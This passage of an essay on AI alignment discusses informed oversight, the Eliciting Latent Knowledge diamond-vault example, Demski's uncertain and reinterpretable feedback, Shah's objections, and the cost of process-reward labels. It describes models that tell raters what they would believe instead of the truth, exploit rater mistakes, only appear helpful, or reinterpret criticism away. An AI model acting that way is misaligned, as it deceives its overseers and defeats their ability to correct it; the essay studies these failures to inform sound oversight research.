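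To judge what a learner did, a rater needs to know whatever the learner knows that bears on the decision. Even a rater who is generally more capable than the learner can lack that knowledge. Christiano calls this the informed oversight problem. For example, a student who copies an essay from an obscure book knows where it came from, but an examiner who has only the essay might have to search a whole library to find that out.

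One answer is to train the learner to report what it knows, but then people have to rate the reports. Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this difficulty in 2021 as the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses as its main example an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and can predict what will happen there. People can see the vault only through a camera. The designers train another part of the system, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" If a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that it still shows the diamond in place, the reporter should answer no.

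People can train the reporter only on cases where they think they know the answer. Suppose they label 10,000 cases, all correctly. A reporter that says what the system knows matches every label, and so does one that says what a person watching the camera would believe, because that person is right in all of these cases. If the camera instead fools people in 10 of the cases and they label those wrongly, the second reporter still matches all 10,000 labels, while the first matches only 9,990.

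The labels here favour the wrong reporter for the same reason that mistaken presses of the reward button favoured the wrong hypothesis in the cleaning robot. A rater who could see inside the reporter might notice that it was predicting people's beliefs. But an honest reporter may also have to model those beliefs to give answers that people can understand, so the rater would have to know what the reporter used its model of those beliefs for. Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered a series of training methods and found a way each might fail.

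Demski's third premise, that raters can supply the right ratings, therefore requires careful raters with good transparency tools and a way to find out relevant facts that only the learner knows. They may have to get those facts from the learner itself, whose honesty is in question.

### Judging general rules

Rohin Shah, who later helped lead the work on MONA, was the *Alignment Newsletter* reviewer who debated the order of feedback with Demski. He doubted that people can give good feedback on reasoning at arbitrarily high levels of abstraction. When people think about general methods, he wrote, they often miss considerations that would be obvious in a particular case.

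For example, raters might approve the rule "leave out medical details that have nothing to do with the patient's complaint" because it sounds sensible. But if a patient with a chest infection takes simvastatin, the rule could lead a model to leave that out, even though simvastatin can interact dangerously with some antibiotics used for chest infections. Shah said it was hard to know how serious the problem was without more concrete examples of high-level feedback.

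Demski can answer part of this objection, because his learner is supposed to apply lessons from particular cases to its general methods, so people don't have to rate the methods directly. But if people judge cases better than rules, the learner has to count a bad result in one case against a rule that people had approved. It then depends even more on generalizing correctly.

Shah also found it "fairly worrying" that the idealized version of Demski's algorithm takes in all the feedback at once. He thinks people need to give feedback as they go, because giving it all at the beginning is too hard. In the medical example, the rater might learn about the dangerous combination only after a patient falls ill. Shah conceded that giving feedback all at once might be acceptable if most of it is about process. Restarting the learner with each new rating would let it use late feedback, but Demski considered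 constant restarts impractical.

Shah argued instead that a learner doesn't have to interpret feedback exactly right, only well enough to produce good results. A learner with a roughly right idea of being helpful, or of accepting correction, would probably be fine. Such a learner would mention the simvastatin without being asked, so the rater wouldn't need to know about it beforehand.

This would make the raters' job much easier, but they would still have to tell a learner that wants to help from one that only wants to appear helpful. Shah's proposal lowers the standard a learner has to meet, but doesn't include a way to check whether a learner meets it.

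Shah preferred another of Demski's arguments, that a learning method should do as well as people could hope for given the limits of their own reasoning. Demski argued that if people could say what a better method would do differently, they could tell the system, and it would take this into account. By that standard, a learner doesn't fail by lacking information that nobody could have given it. But the standard doesn't protect people when the learner has information its raters lack, because the raters don't know what to ask for.

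### Ratings that may be wrong

Because raters make mistakes, Demski proposes treating their ratings as evidence. In *Learning Normativity*, he gives the example of a child learning to speak, who hears plenty of mistakes but almost always learns the language. He therefore wants feedback to be uncertain, so that a learner never takes a rating as completely reliable, and reinterpretable, so that the learner can revise its interpretation of earlier ratings.

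The Boltzmann model is a standard way to represent uncertain feedback. In this model, people usually choose the better option but sometimes choose a worse one. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(βv), where v is the option's value and β measures how reliably people choose the better option. With β = 1, a person picks an option worth 2 over one worth 1 about 73% of the time, and an option worth 4 over one worth 1 about 95% of the time. Shah suspects that the model works well simply because it treats feedback as uncertain, and thinks that doing so may often be enough.

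Combining several raters' judgments can correct for occasional slips, but not for a fact that all the raters lack. Suppose a learner starts 50% confident that the clarithromycin advice is good, and assumes that each rater judges correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others. If ten raters approve, the learner's odds that the advice is good rise to 9¹⁰ to 1, or about 3.5 billion to 1. But if none of the raters knew about the combination with simvastatin, their approvals are no evidence that it is safe.

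The learner can allow for this possibility. Suppose it gives a 10% chance that all the raters lack an important fact and would approve the advice whether or not it was good. Ten approvals then raise its confidence that the advice is good to only about 81%. If it later learns that none of the raters knew about the combination, its confidence should return to 50%, apart from what the danger itself implies about the advice.

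That last correction requires reinterpretable feedback, because the learner has to revise what it concluded from old ratings. Demski points out that this is awkward for machine learning, which normally improves a system's score on a fixed measure. If the learner also has to work out what people meant by their ratings, the measure has to change as it learns.

A learner with bad goals could dismiss criticism by reinterpreting it, so any learner that attributes a bad rating to the raters' ignorance should tell them which fact they lack and let them reconsider. The raters would still have to check the claim, but that may be easier than thinking of the missing fact themselves.

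### Few labels and many steps

Even well-informed raters could judge only a small part of what a learner does. The DeepMind team had 7,118 training problems. In the training runs that used the process reward model, the learner proposed 96 candidates for every step and the process reward model picked the best. At about six steps per solution, one pass through the problems takes about four million ratings, far more than the 9,856 labels people had supplied.

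Lightman and colleagues' 800,000 labels would cover only a fifth of those four million ratings. At 30 seconds per label, one person would need more than three years of full-time work to provide just those 800,000. Researchers can use people's time better by asking them to label the solutions the rater would learn most from. Lightman and colleagues found that this selection, called active learning, made process supervision significantly more effective. Whole-process feedback would require far more ratings, because it covers much more than written steps.

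Expert labels are expensive, so researchers often estimate them automatically. In *MM-PRM* (2025), a model continues the solution many times from a given step, and the step's rating is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. If six of eight continuations succeed, the step gets 0.75. This works in mathematics, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer.

Elsewhere, the same method can reward bad reasoning that leads to a good score. If the score measured the doctor's satisfaction at the end of a consultation, leaving out the simvastatin might raise it. Farquhar and colleagues exclude such estimates from MONA because they depend on results, and the experiment with the frozen model supports that decision. The easiest way to get many step ratings therefore weakens their main advantage over outcome feedback.

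Fixed programs can check some steps without any labels. In *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, each operation has specified types of input and output, and a program checks that every use matches them. Such a program could confirm that a step meant to produce a date did so, but not that the date was right.

A learned rater can assess more than that, but it has to generalize from its labels, and *VeriGate* (2026), among other works, warns that models can learn to exploit the rater's mistakes. The learner has to generalize as well. One of the DeepMind models got 17.8% of GSM8K problems wrong when it chose the most common answer, but 64.6% of easier problems from MATH, which it hadn't trained on. All the models got between 60% and 70% of the MATH problems wrong, and the kind of feedback made no noticeable difference. This tested skill, not goals, but it gives no sign that training on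 step ratings carries over to new problems better than training on answers.

The hardest generalization is from cases people can judge to cases they can't, since people have no reliable labels for the second kind. Designers can partly test it by withholding a fact from the raters and then having people who know the fact check the learner's work. The programming experiment worked much like this. Its rater ignored whether the tests covered the whole problem, and the researchers used better tests to see what the model had learned. Such an experiment can show how a learner treats raters who lack a fact that the experimenters know, but the learner may treat them differently when it alone knows the fact.
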